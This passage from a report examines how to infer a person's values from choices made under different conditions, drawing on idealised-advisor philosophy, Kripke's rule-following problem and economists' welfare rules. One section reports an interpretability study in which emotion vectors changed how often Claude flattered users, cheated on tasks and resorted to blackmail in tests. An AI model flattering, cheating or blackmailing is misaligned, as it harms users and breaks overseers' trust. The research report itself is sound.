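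In other cases, it's less clear which state to trust. Ariely and Loewenstein cite a study of heroin users who were receiving a substitute drug. They valued an extra dose, to be received the following week, about half as much when asked just after a dose as when asked just before one. If we trust people more when they aren't craving something, we should conclude that heroin is worth less to them than they think when they crave it. But that rule is doubtful, because it also implies that we should measure how much people value food by asking them after dinner.

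### When a feeling is part of a value

A feeling that affects a choice may interfere with what the person values, be part of what they value, or help them notice what they value.

Fear often keeps people from acting on their values. *Normal Human Variation*, an article on the ethics of altering people's moral behaviour, discusses Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a flight while others stayed in their seats. The article points out that the others were afraid, not that they thought it would be wrong to stop the terrorist. If we had removed their fear and they had then helped, it would be natural to say that fear had kept them from doing what they valued.

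Grief is different because it can be part of how a person values someone. Suppose Mr Smith turns down a better job in another city because he wants to stay near his late wife's grave. A drug that removed his grief would lead him to take the job. We could conclude that grief was stopping him from pursuing his career, but missing his wife is part of how he values her, and he might refuse the drug for that reason even if he knew he would be happier on it.

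Compassion can direct someone's attention to something they already valued. Nora might walk past a charity's collection box every day for a year, then meet a child the charity has helped and give £50. She may have cared about such children all along without thinking about them.

The same feeling can also work in the other ways. Nora might feel afraid on a dark street because she has noticed someone following her, even though she can't yet say what she noticed. Grief might lead Mr Smith to sell a house he will badly miss. Compassion for one child might lead Nora to give to that child when the same money could have helped ten others.

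Let *e* be the strength of a feeling. If the feeling is part of what someone values, the reward function depends on *e*. If it interferes, the planner depends on *e*. If it helps them notice something, *e* changes what they know or attend to. Setting *e* to zero may change the choice in any of the three cases, so we can't infer from the change which case applies.

We can sometimes test whether a feeling affects a decision because it draws attention to facts. We could suppress Nora's compassion, make sure she understood and considered everything she had learned from meeting the child, and see whether she still gave £50. If she did, her compassion had probably mattered because it made her think about those facts. If she gave nothing, we might have removed a distortion or part of what she cared about.

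The invariance assumption would settle this by requiring that her values don't depend on *e*. That seemed reasonable for hurry at lunch, but for grief it would mean deciding in advance that Mr Smith's attachment to his wife's grave is not a value if it disappears with his grief. We also can't avoid the problem by calling the absence of feeling neutral, because whether calm is the right condition is part of what we are trying to find out.

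### How much of a brain we can simulate

Magnetic pulses and drugs affect many cells at once, and nobody can rerun the same choice with the pulse or drug removed. With a working model of a brain, we could change one group of neurons and rerun the same moment. Such models now exist for fruit flies and have made some correct predictions about interventions.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model from a map of the connections between more than 125,000 neurons in a fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the charge they leave, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube also became active. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections,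 that motor neuron became active in only 1 of 100 simulations.

They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, and used light to activate the same types in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and only 4 did. The model was less accurate about which neurons a fly needs to respond to sugar. Earlier experiments had identified five such types, but only three had a large effect when silenced in the model.

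The model leaves out *neuromodulation*, in which chemicals such as serotonin change how neurons respond to one another. Shiu and colleagues think this omission may explain some of the model's errors. Without neuromodulation, the model also can't simulate even a fly's version of the citalopram experiment.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the simulated fly can't form memories because the connections between its neurons never change. We could not use a model like this to study anything that depends on learning, including most of Nora's tastes.

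*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes between a *simulation*, which produces the same outputs as a brain, and an *emulation*, which produces them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their opinions convincingly, but if we asked it about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. We would need an emulation of Nora to trust the results of changing something inside it.

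The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record every signal from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain. Observing a brain without disturbing it often leaves several versions of a model that fit equally well, so researchers also need to intervene on living brains to build the model.

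Less detailed models of human brains may arrive sooner. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. Such imaging can't pick out individual neurons. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists also disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. A model could accurately predict Nora's brain activity under ordinary conditions and still mispredict what would happen if we suppressed her fear.

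### Changing emotions inside a language model

Language models express preferences, and researchers already have nearly complete access to their internals. Researchers can read and change every number a model computes, and can ask it the same question again with one thing changed.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used this access to study Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity across each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result for each emotion was an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity that represents it. They stress that finding such patterns doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

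To measure Claude's preferences, researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Claude tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector and to reject those that activated the "hostile" one.

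The researchers then added a vector to the model's activity while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would go from choosing an activity over some alternative half the time to choosing it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had correlated with stronger preferences in the first test also tended to raise the scores more when added.

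This is much better evidence of cause and effect than we have for people, because we don't have to worry that the pulses were wearing off or that the volunteers in one group were more generous to begin with. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* notes that all the pieces of such a model and their interactions are visible, so the remaining task is to explain what they do in terms people understand.

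But the explanations we considered for Nora's compassion still apply. Adding the "blissful" vector might change what Claude wants, or it might bias Claude's answers without changing what it wants. Or, since the researchers added the vector to the words describing an activity, Claude might have taken the activity to be more pleasant, as if the question had been about formatting tables for a grateful friend. We could test for this last effect by asking Claude to describe the activity while the vector was active. If the description stayed the same, we would still not know whether the change in choices was a change in values.

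The unaltered model doesn't provide a neutral standard either. Its emotion vectors are already active when it considers an activity, and their strength correlates with its preferences. If we set them all to zero, we would learn what Claude chooses without them, but not whether the vectors had been distorting its preferences or were part of those preferences.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion vectors affect how often Claude flatters users, cheats on tasks and resorts to blackmail in tests. If a vector made blackmail more common, most people would say it distorted Claude's values, but if it made blackmail rarer, they might say it revealed Claude's real values. They would then be using their own opinion of blackmail to decide which of Claude's choices reflect its values.

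## Whether calling some conditions ideal assumes the values it should find

Every experiment so far has needed an assumption about when Nora chooses well. We could make that assumption openly. Suppose we name a set of ideal conditions, *i*, and say that she values *x* more than *y* if and only if she would choose *x* over *y* in those conditions:

*R*(*x*) > *R*(*y*) if and only if π({*x*, *y*}, *i*) = *x*.

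The definition then rules out the sign flip, which would make Nora loathe whatever she picks in *i*. With a causal model of her brain, we would only have to set *i* and see what she chose. But if we picked *i* because we already had a view of what she ought to want, her choice would just reflect that view.

Philosophers have debated definitions like this since the nineteenth century. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces them to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one that people fully acquainted with both would prefer. Such definitions appeal most to *subjectivists*, who think that things are good for a person because that person wants them, and not the other way round. Most of these philosophers are defining what is good for a person, and Nora may also value things that do her no good, such as the welfare of strangers, but the problem of choosing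 conditions is the same in both cases.

### What Brandt and Railton ask for

On the simplest subjectivist view, whatever Nora wants is good for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the easy counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug only because they don't know its long-term effects.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed testing desires through what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts at moments when they could make a difference. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment, or if the treatment would produce it. The facts must be supported by the science of the day and public evidence, and nobody may sway the person with prestige, rewards or evaluative language. If Nora pictured a sluggish afternoon whenever she reached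 for the cake, and still wanted it after many lunches, her desire for cake would be rational. A childhood fear of dogs would also be rational if no facts could shift it.

We might go further and ask what Nora would want if she knew everything about the lives open to her, including how it felt to live them, but that knowledge could change her too much. In Shemmer's example, a labourer with little schooling would enjoy proving theorems if he had learned mathematics and experienced the pleasure of it, but it doesn't follow that a difficult theorem would be good for him now.

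In two 1986 papers, Peter Railton's answer was to treat the informed person as an adviser. The adviser knows everything about the actual person and their circumstances, makes no errors of reasoning, and always takes the best means to an end. We ask what the adviser would want the actual person to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, which would make him worse. An informed Lonnie isn't thirsty, but he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

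| View | Condition we set | What we ask |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | What does she want? |
| Brandt | Repeated, vivid exposure to the available facts | Which desires does she have afterwards? |
| Full experience | Knowledge of every life open to her, from the inside | What does she want for herself? |
| Railton | Full and vivid information, no errors of reasoning | What does she want her actual self to want? |

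Brandt's and Railton's tests are different queries to a causal model. To apply Brandt's, we intervene on Nora and read off her desires. To apply Railton's, we intervene to create the adviser and then show her the original Nora, so one calculation includes two versions of the same person.

### Whether one person could take in every life

David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how someone presents them. Nora could learn about an operation from a table of survival rates, a photograph or a patient's diary. All three might be accurate, yet each might leave her with a different wish. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help much. If she vividly pictured what her stomach does to food, she might lose her appetite for both cake and fruit.

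In the mid-1990s Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb objected that an adviser who knows what every life is like must have lived them all, or done something close to it. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An adviser who lives Nora's possible lives one after another can experience a kiss as her first in only one of them. The writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, outlines Sobel's alternative, in which the adviser forgets each life before starting the next. She can then experience every first kiss as a first, but she judges each life from a different standpoint, and her judgements may conflict.

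Rosati's version concerns character. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that choosing between two flavours of ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop. You can fully appreciate either life only if you are already a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she might have no character of her own left on which to base a preference.

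A causal model would solve part of this. We could run a separate copy of Nora through each life, so that living one doesn't change how she experiences another, and ask each copy how good her life was. But somebody has to compare the answers. If the teacher gives her life eight out of ten and the sailor gives hers seven, they may be using different scales. If we ask one Nora to live both lives and compare them, she might prefer whichever came last. We could test for this by running both orders, but we would still need a reason to trust one order or a rule for combining the two.

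The easiest reply to Rosati's objections is to require less than full information. Norlin points out that the objections apply only to theories with that requirement. A theory could instead appeal to what Nora would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself speaks of ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person has the available information and isn't in emotional distress. Weaker conditions make the adviser possible, but they also make the choice of conditions explicit. Someone has to decide how much information is enough, which isn't necessary when the standard is full information, since there is nothing left to learn.

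Another reply, from a reader of Gwern's summary, is that a theory needn't rank every pair of lives. The word "bald" is useful even though some heads are borderline. If some informed versions of Nora favoured teaching and others favoured the sea, we could say that neither life is better for her and still rule out a life that none of them wanted. This is partial identification again, and it seems right to judge the theories by that standard.

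Gwern also suggests dropping the premise that the adviser never errs, because no method of judging lives could meet that standard. This reply is harder for a subjectivist to accept. If the adviser's verdict is what makes a life good for Nora, it can be vague or unstable, but we could call it mistaken only by relying on some other account of what is good.

### When the condition changes what it should measure

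Defining something by what would happen under a certain condition can go wrong, because the condition may change the thing being defined. Robert Shope named this the *conditional fallacy* in 1978. Suppose Nora knows nothing about pensions and should take a class. A fully informed Nora would not want to take it, because she would already know what it taught. If we defined Nora's good as what she would want for herself when fully informed, we would wrongly conclude that the class would do her no good.

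The philosopher Michael Smith discusses a self-control case with the same structure. A squash player has lost badly and is so angry that he will hit his opponent if he walks over to shake hands. A perfectly calm version of him would cross the court and shake hands, but the angry man should leave.

Railton's adviser avoids both mistakes. She can want Nora to take the class without wanting to take it herself, and a calm adviser can tell the squash player to go home. But this repair weakens the connection between a person's good and what can motivate that person, and that connection first attracted many people to subjectivism. In Robert Johnson's example, a man believes he is James Bond. An adviser without the delusion would want him to see a psychiatrist, but that consideration can't motivate him while he thinks he is Bond. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, answers Johnson and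 Sobel that the advice still depends closely on the actual person's psychology.

Rosati doubts that this is close enough. The adviser needs empathy to understand how Nora's bluntness hurts her friends, but if Nora has little empathy, she may have no reason to care what the adviser wants for her. In Norlin's comparison, somebody who hates chocolate doesn't have to order the pie that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would choose. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be. If Nora wishes she were kinder, she already has reason to listen to an empathetic adviser. This reply works only for people who have such an ideal.

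The adviser also has to care about the person she is advising. Sobel worried that an adviser who had known far richer lives might think Nora's life so poor that Nora would be better off dead. Gwern dismisses this as treating an ideal judge too much like a human being, but Railton's adviser is a version of Nora, so a human reaction from her would be no surprise. Shemmer argues that if the adviser wants leisure for herself and hard work for Nora, we should conclude that she perversely wants Nora to suffer, not that hard work is good for Nora. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent to someone means trying to promote their well-being, which is what the theory set out to define.

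Shemmer tries to avoid the circle by requiring only that the adviser's advice be reasonable and that someone Nora has good reason to trust could in principle see why it is justified. Shemmer considers four interpretations of Railton's theory and finds one that is coherent and gives definite answers, but concludes that those answers clash with ordinary ideas of what is good for people.

In this report's terms, the conditional fallacy looks like a failure of the invariance assumption. We wanted Nora's values at lunch but measured them in *i*, where they are different. That description fits if Nora already has values and we use her choices in *i* to detect them. A subjectivist who defines Nora's values by her choices in *i* has a different problem, because under that definition those choices can't misrepresent her values.

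### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, illustrates this point with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a fresh battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and a fresh battery couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if Nora's attitudes make things good for her, why should we improve the attitudes first?

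Subjectivists could answer that the improved attitudes give more plausible results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks that adjusting a theory to get the right answers is ad hoc without some further reason. They could also say, as David Lewis did, that people already try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He accepts that a philosopher who wants to reform the ordinary idea of value could idealise for this reason. Sobel observes that many leading subjectivists were proposing such a reform, so Enoch's conclusion applies to fewer of them than it seems to.

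Sobel's main answer is that we idealise to make sure a desire is really for its object. Suppose someone wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If her desire would vanish once she understood what the marriage would be like, there is a good sense in which she never wanted that marriage.

Sobel compares this with finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The tester could do all this without knowing or caring which flavour the person would prefer. The procedure has an independent fact to track, as Enoch requires, but that fact is what each flavour tastes like to the person, not which flavour is better.

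This seems to meet Enoch's challenge for information, but it does much less for the other conditions. Nora doesn't necessarily know more about cake when she is calm than when she is frightened, and after thinking for an hour she may only have rehearsed what she already knew. To justify calm or long reflection in Sobel's way, we would have to show that they help people understand their options, and sometimes they hinder it. Mr Smith, for example, may understand what it would mean to leave his wife's grave only while he is grieving.

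Even the ice-cream test involves deciding what "the option" is. If Nora always has ice cream after garlic soup, then that is the option she would be getting, and a forecast she makes with a clean palate is false. Similarly, cake eaten in five minutes may be a different experience from cake eaten in thirty. Accurate information about an option includes the conditions in which she would have it, so we can't use accuracy alone to choose those conditions.

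Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, maintains his objection against Sobel's reply. Other philosophers have tried to keep what is attractive in Sobel's answer while changing the role of idealisation. Donald Hubin appeals only to what people actually want for its own sake, and uses information to work out how to get it. Eden Lin argued in 2019 that subjectivists needn't idealise, because they can look at a person's attitudes in the world where that person gets the thing in question. On this view, if Nora would love pineapple once she ate it, that is enough to make it good for her, though she has no desire for it now. This removes the fully informed adviser, but heroin is an obvious difficulty, since people often want it more once they have it. Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires idealising people's attitudes, but that both sides have overlooked how many different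 purposes idealising can serve.

### The same problem with meaning

The same problem arises in the philosophy of language, in a case where hardly anyone doubts the right answer. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Suppose Nora has never added a number as large as 57. Her past sums all fit addition, but they also fit a function Kripke calls *quus*, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. What fact about Nora makes 125, rather than 5, the correct answer to 68 + 57?

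One natural answer, that Nora is disposed to reply "125", is not enough, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, her dispositions fit a strange function for which her wrong answers are correct. To say that she means addition and gets it wrong, we have to set aside some of her dispositions, just as we set aside some of her lunches.

So we might look at what she would say in ideal conditions. To finish a sum too long for a lifetime, she would need a much larger brain, and Kripke points out that we have no idea what she would say with one. She might go mad. We could stipulate that the larger brain lets her carry out what she intends by "plus". Then she would give the right answer, but we would have used her meaning to describe the conditions that were supposed to determine it.

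Paul Boghossian, in "The Rule-Following Considerations" (1989), showed that the difficulty extends beyond enormous numbers to ordinary words such as "horse". On a dark night Nora might call a cow a horse. Her word "horse" doesn't mean "horse, or cow on a dark night", so we want to exclude dark nights. But she could also make the mistake in daylight if she believed that the farmer had painted a horse to look like a cow, or that the field contained only horses. Endlessly many beliefs could mislead her. We can exclude them all by requiring that she have no beliefs that would make her misapply the word, but this again uses the meaning we wanted to explain.

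The parallel with values is close. Railton's adviser never fails to take the best means to her ends. To check this in a causal model, we would have to know her ends, which the theory was supposed to give us. It would not be enough to check that her choices are consistent, for example that she never prefers cake to fruit, fruit to yoghurt and yoghurt to cake, because a person who consistently picks what she likes least would also pass. "Relevant information", "freedom from bias" and "benevolence" have the same defect, because applying them requires some idea of what is good for Nora.

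We can set conditions such as "thirty minutes for lunch", "has heard the running costs of both light bulbs", or even a limit on Nora's pulse without knowing what she values, so they pass Boghossian's test. However, the test concerns only how we describe a condition. We can describe half an hour without mentioning Nora's values, but that doesn't show that her choices after half an hour express them.

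Some philosophers think Kripke's problem has a solution. Jared Warren argued in 2020 that a disposition to do long sums can be built from simpler ones. Nora can add any two digits and carry a one, and every sum, however long, consists of steps like these. This is promising for arithmetic, where we know how the steps combine. We have no comparable procedure for combining small preferences into a view about how to live, and people could reasonably disagree about whether any procedure we proposed was the right one.

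### Normative does not mean arbitrary

Choosing conditions is normative, since even a perfect model of Nora's brain wouldn't settle which of her choices show what she values. But we can still have better reasons for choosing some conditions than others. We have a reason to prefer Nora's choice of a pill after she has read the label to her choice after a blow to the head, and Sobel gives a general account of that reason. Norlin describes a similar practice with colour, where people count something as yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of observer in certain conditions. People can have reasons to prefer daylight to a red lamp for judging colours, even if being yellow is only a matter of how things look.

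We could also ask Nora which conditions she trusts. Rosati proposes something similar, that a person's good depends on what she would want in conditions she herself accepts as authoritative when sober and alert. An observer then can't simply impose a favourite condition on Nora. But she may be torn about which conditions to trust, just as she is torn about dessert, and she could also be wrong. Someone who trusts only the choices made after consulting a horoscope might abandon that view on learning more about horoscopes.

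Defining ideal conditions as the ones Nora would trust if she were in ideal conditions is circular. Let *E*(*c*) be the set of conditions that Nora would trust if she were in condition *c*. We might require that she would trust an ideal condition while in it, so that *c* belongs to *E*(*c*), but this test is too easy to pass. A monastery, a trading floor and brainwashing could all pass it. A year in the monastery might convince her that silence lets people see what matters, a year on the trading floor might convince her that pressure does, and a skilled brainwasher would make sure that she came out grateful for the treatment.

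Adding more checks doesn't avoid the problem either. If we let the person think for a week, she could have found a mistake in the second week, and if a panel of her copies reviews her reasoning, another panel could review theirs. Stopping early is a practical compromise for anyone trying to discover a fact, but it is more awkward for a subjectivist, because the stopping point helps determine what is true.

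The best hope is that Nora would want the same things after a week, a month or a year, with or without the panel, because then nobody would have to choose between these conditions. Where different conditions would lead her to want different things, there may be no fact about what she values until she makes up her mind. She could treat each version of herself as an adviser and decide how far to listen. That would be reasonable for Nora, but it gives little help to an assistant that has to act before she decides.

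### One assumption for many values

Even if we have to make a normative assumption, we gain something over listing Nora's values ourselves, because a single assumption can help identify many of them.

Suppose Nora faces 20 separate choices between two options, such as cake or fruit, the bus or a walk, and a novel or television. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of preferences, so specifying hers directly takes 20 yes-or-no decisions. If we instead pick one of eight candidate conditions, we make only three decisions, and we can then use the causal model to work out all 20 preferences. In general, picking one of *k* conditions takes log₂ *k* decisions, compared with *n* decisions to specify *n* preferences directly. If Nora faces 20 new choices next month, we don't have to make any more decisions.

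This reduces the number of decisions only if the list of conditions is short. If we may set any pattern of brain activity, each of the million sets of preferences could have a condition that produces it. Choosing a condition would then take as many decisions as listing the preferences, and we could get any answer we wanted.

Sobel has a good reply to the suspicion that subjectivists choose their conditions to get the answers they want. Someone rigging a theory would be unlikely to pick full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. But a causal model would remove this protection, because we could compute Nora's choices under a thousand conditions in an afternoon and then find reasons to favour the condition that gave the answers we wanted. To keep the advantage of a general assumption, we would have to choose the conditions before seeing what they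 imply, as the ice-cream tester does.

A general assumption can also be easier to agree on. Many countries let people cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller within a set number of days. Legislators can support such a law without agreeing on what people should buy, because they agree that a decision made while the seller is present is less trustworthy than one made after he has left. Nora's doctor might hope she prefers fruit, while her brother, who owns a bakery, might hope she prefers cake. They could still agree in advance to go by what she chooses when she has half an hour and knows what is in each dessert.

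Agreement of this kind breaks down when the dispute about values is also a dispute about conditions. Shemmer imagines an informed adviser who goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The adviser now wants the actual person to convert too. A believer might say that the adviser has understood something, while an atheist might say that he has gone wrong. They can agree on "full information" only until someone asks whether the experience of conversion counts as information. Mr Smith's grief would raise a similar problem, because people who disagree about whether he should take the job will often disagree about whether to trust him when he is sad.

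People may also stop supporting a choice of ideal conditions when they see its result. John Rawls, who defined a person's good by the plan of life they would choose with full information and careful thought, imagined a talented man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls first thought the man might be neurotic, but accepted that if this really was his nature, counting grass was good for him. Rawls therefore trusted his general definition more than his opinion of grass-counting.

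Many people would instead say that something must have been wrong with the conditions. This can be reasonable, since we have to test a general assumption against something, and a few values that we are sure of are the obvious place to start. We could use those values to choose a condition, then use that condition to identify the rest. But if we added an exception whenever Nora's informed and unhurried choices displeased us, each exception would be another decision about her values, and after enough of them we would have written the list of her values ourselves.

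## Rules for choosing which conditions count

Perhaps we could record what Nora chooses under many conditions and use a general rule to combine the results, instead of singling out ideal conditions. Nobody would then have to decide whether calm is better than grief. Economists have developed several such rules, mostly to help governments decide how to present options to people. June Ku has written another in computer code, for an AI that has a complete model of a person's brain. All of these rules still need a normative assumption, but some need a much milder one than we would need to pick the ideal conditions ourselves.

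### Trusting what no condition reverses

The most cautious rule is unanimity. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) counts *x* as better than *y* for a person who never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Suppose Nora takes cake at rushed lunches and fruit at unhurried ones, but never takes a stale bread roll when she could have either dessert. Under this rule, both desserts are better for her than the roll, but the rule doesn't rank the cake against the fruit.

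The rule also works with amounts of money. Bernheim imagines a man who has two tickets to a football game. The least he would accept for them varies with the circumstances, but is always between $50 and $60. Bernheim would take that range as the value of the tickets to him, without asking which price is the right one.

Bernheim proves that unanimity is the only rule that meets three requirements. The rule must not rank options in a circle, it must rank *x* above *y* if the person never takes *y* when *x* is available, and it must never imply that a choice we have decided to respect was a mistake. If a rule ranked fruit above cake even though Nora sometimes takes cake when fruit is available, it would imply that she was wrong to take the cake, which the last requirement forbids. Unanimity can't produce a circle because if fruit ranked above cake, cake above yoghurt and yoghurt above fruit,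 Nora could take nothing from a menu of all three.

The values we infer then depend on which choices we respect. Bernheim discards choices that rest on a misunderstanding beforehand. His example is an American in London who looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. We can call this a mistake without a theory of what pedestrians value, because the pedestrian thought the road was clear and would have waited after seeing the bus.

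Bernheim also gives the example of two investments that are worth the same, apart from rounding. In one, $10 grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. Someone who would pay more for the second may be unable to work out compound interest, or the two descriptions may have drawn their attention to different things they care about, so Bernheim would also test their understanding. If they failed the test, we could discard their choices about the first investment and keep their choices about the second.

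Bernheim and two colleagues used pairs of investments like these to evaluate a lesson on compound interest. People learned the material and said they used it, but on average their decisions were no better, so test scores alone would have made the lesson look more successful than it was. People had responded to the parts of the lesson meant to motivate them, and they offered more for investments whether or not they had been undervaluing those investments.

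This method of finding mistakes doesn't settle Nora's case. If she knows what is on offer and takes cake because she is rushed, she hasn't misunderstood anything. Bernheim argues that economic research has never shown people to be wrong about what they want for its own sake, so we would have to respect both her rushed choice and her unhurried one. Because those choices conflict, we can't use unanimity to rank cake and fruit.

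A causal model would make this problem worse. When we knew how each condition distorted Nora's choices, extra conditions could only help. Under unanimity, a new condition can only remove rankings. If we could stimulate any group of neurons, some pattern would probably make her take the stale roll, and eventually we would have no rankings left. To keep any, we would have to say which interventions don't count, and for most of them we couldn't point to a misunderstanding as a reason to exclude them.

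Still, an incomplete ranking is sometimes enough. Many American employers enrol workers in a pension plan at a default contribution rate, which the workers can change. Workers behave as though changing it were extremely burdensome, and economists disagree about whether the burden is real or just reflects procrastination. Bernheim and colleagues found that the answer matters surprisingly little for choosing the best default, because only people who change the rate bear the burden, and they tend to be the people for whom it is small.

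Unanimity can also give a wrong answer. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) describes an objection that Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues raised in 2012. Someone might always choose one option over another they prefer because they notice only the first when both are available. If the canteen keeps its fruit in a dark corner, Nora may take cake every day without seeing the fruit, and unanimity would count cake as better for her even if she prefers fruit.

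Bernheim could reply that the person misunderstood her options, so we should discard those choices. That seems right, and a causal model would help, because we could check whether she had noticed the fruit and, if she hadn't, make her notice it. But we would have to look for the problem, because the choices alone would not reveal it.

The rule also excludes the sign flip by assumption, because Nora's choices would agree on the roll just as consistently if she always picked what she liked least.

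### People who choose the same way every time

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) apply a similar idea to groups. They assume that people who would make the same choice in every frame choose what they prefer, but they don't assume this of anyone else. But researchers usually see each person in only one frame, so they don't know who is consistent.

Suppose a company randomly assigns its employees to one of two pension plan defaults. When joining is the default, 90% end up in the plan, compared with 50% when staying out is the default. What do the consistent employees, those who would make the same choice under either default, prefer?

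Assume for now that a default can attract people but never put them off. Then the 50% of employees who join when staying out is the default would also join if joining were the default. The 10% who stay out when joining is the default would also stay out under either default. Together, these 60% of employees choose consistently, and 83% of them (50/60) prefer to join. The other 40% of employees follow the default.

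But some employees might reject whatever the company seems to be pushing. They can make up at most 10% of the workforce, because they would opt out when joining is the default, and only 10% of employees do that.

| Contrary | Always join | Never join | Follow the default | Share of consistent employees who join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 83% |
| 5% | 45% | 5% | 45% | 90% |
| 10% | 40% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

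All three rows would produce the same 90% and 50%, so if we drop the assumption that defaults only attract, we can say only that between 83% and 100% of the consistent employees prefer to join. With causal models of the employees, we could rerun each person's decision under the other default and count how many were contrary. This would give us the exact figure and identify which employees were consistent.

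We would still be assuming that consistent people choose well. Goldin and Reck point out that this assumption fails when someone makes the same mistake in every frame. For example, a person who is too impatient might take a small payment today over a larger one tomorrow, whichever is the default. We could look for such mistakes by having people decide again in a different mood or with more time, but fewer people would count as consistent each time we added a condition.

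### What the people who switch prefer

The company needs to know what the other employees, who follow the default, prefer. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, argues that their preferences matter most when choosing a default, because the default doesn't change what anyone else ends up with. But their choices reveal the least about what they want. If someone joins only when joining is the default, we can't infer whether they want to join.

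One response is that people who switch with the default have no preference worth respecting, so 83% is the final answer. Goldin and Reck mention this view but also consider what follows if these people do have preferences. If defaults only draw people toward them, the share of all employees who prefer to join is between 50%, if none of those who follow the default prefer to join, and 90%, if all of them do. If some employees may choose whichever option is not the default, the range widens to between 40% and 100%.

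Suppose 55% of employees, instead of 50%, had joined when staying out was the default. A majority would then join under either default, yet the wider range would allow for as few as 45% preferring to join. This would happen if the contrary employees and those who follow the default all wanted to stay out.

People who switch may want different things from people who don't, so inferring the first group's preferences from the second group's choices can go badly wrong. Suppose half of the employees would gain £1,000 from joining and the other half would lose £50. Opting out of the default takes an effort that everyone would pay £100 to avoid. The first half will always join, because gaining £1,000 is worth the effort. The second half will follow the default, because avoiding a £50 loss isn't. If we inferred from the consistent employees that everyone prefers to join, we would be wrong about every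 employee who switches.

Comparing people who have the same age, income and job might help, but only if these characteristics account for any link between people's preferences and their tendency to follow the default. In data on company pension plans, Goldin and Reck found that the two were strongly related. They also found that employees likely to leave within two years were especially likely to prefer staying out of the plan.

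Another method is to change how easily the default sways people. Suppose our 90% and 50% came from employees who had to remember a ten-digit number while they decided. Among employees with nothing to remember, 85% join when that is the default and 60% join when it isn't. If a default only ever draws people toward it, 60% of this group would join under either default and 15% would stay out under either, so 75% are consistent. Removing the distraction therefore makes another 15% of employees consistent. These are made up of 10% who prefer to join and 5% who prefer not to, so two thirds of the newly consistent employees want to be in the plan.

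We learn something from this about people who used to switch, and we could use a causal model to identify them. Goldin and Reck assume that the distraction changes how much the default sways people but not what they prefer, and that it makes nobody more consistent. They suggest that time pressure could serve the same purpose, because it is unlikely to change what people want. That is easy to believe when people are choosing a pension plan, but in Nora's case it is the invariance assumption we have been trying to justify, together with the assumption that her unhurried choice is the one to trust.

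Some employees would still follow the default with nothing to distract them. We could search for a condition in which each of them would make the same choice under both defaults, but we might find two such conditions that give opposite answers for the same person. For example, an employee might join under either default after visiting a retired uncle, but stay out under either default after a holiday.

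### Weights and worst cases

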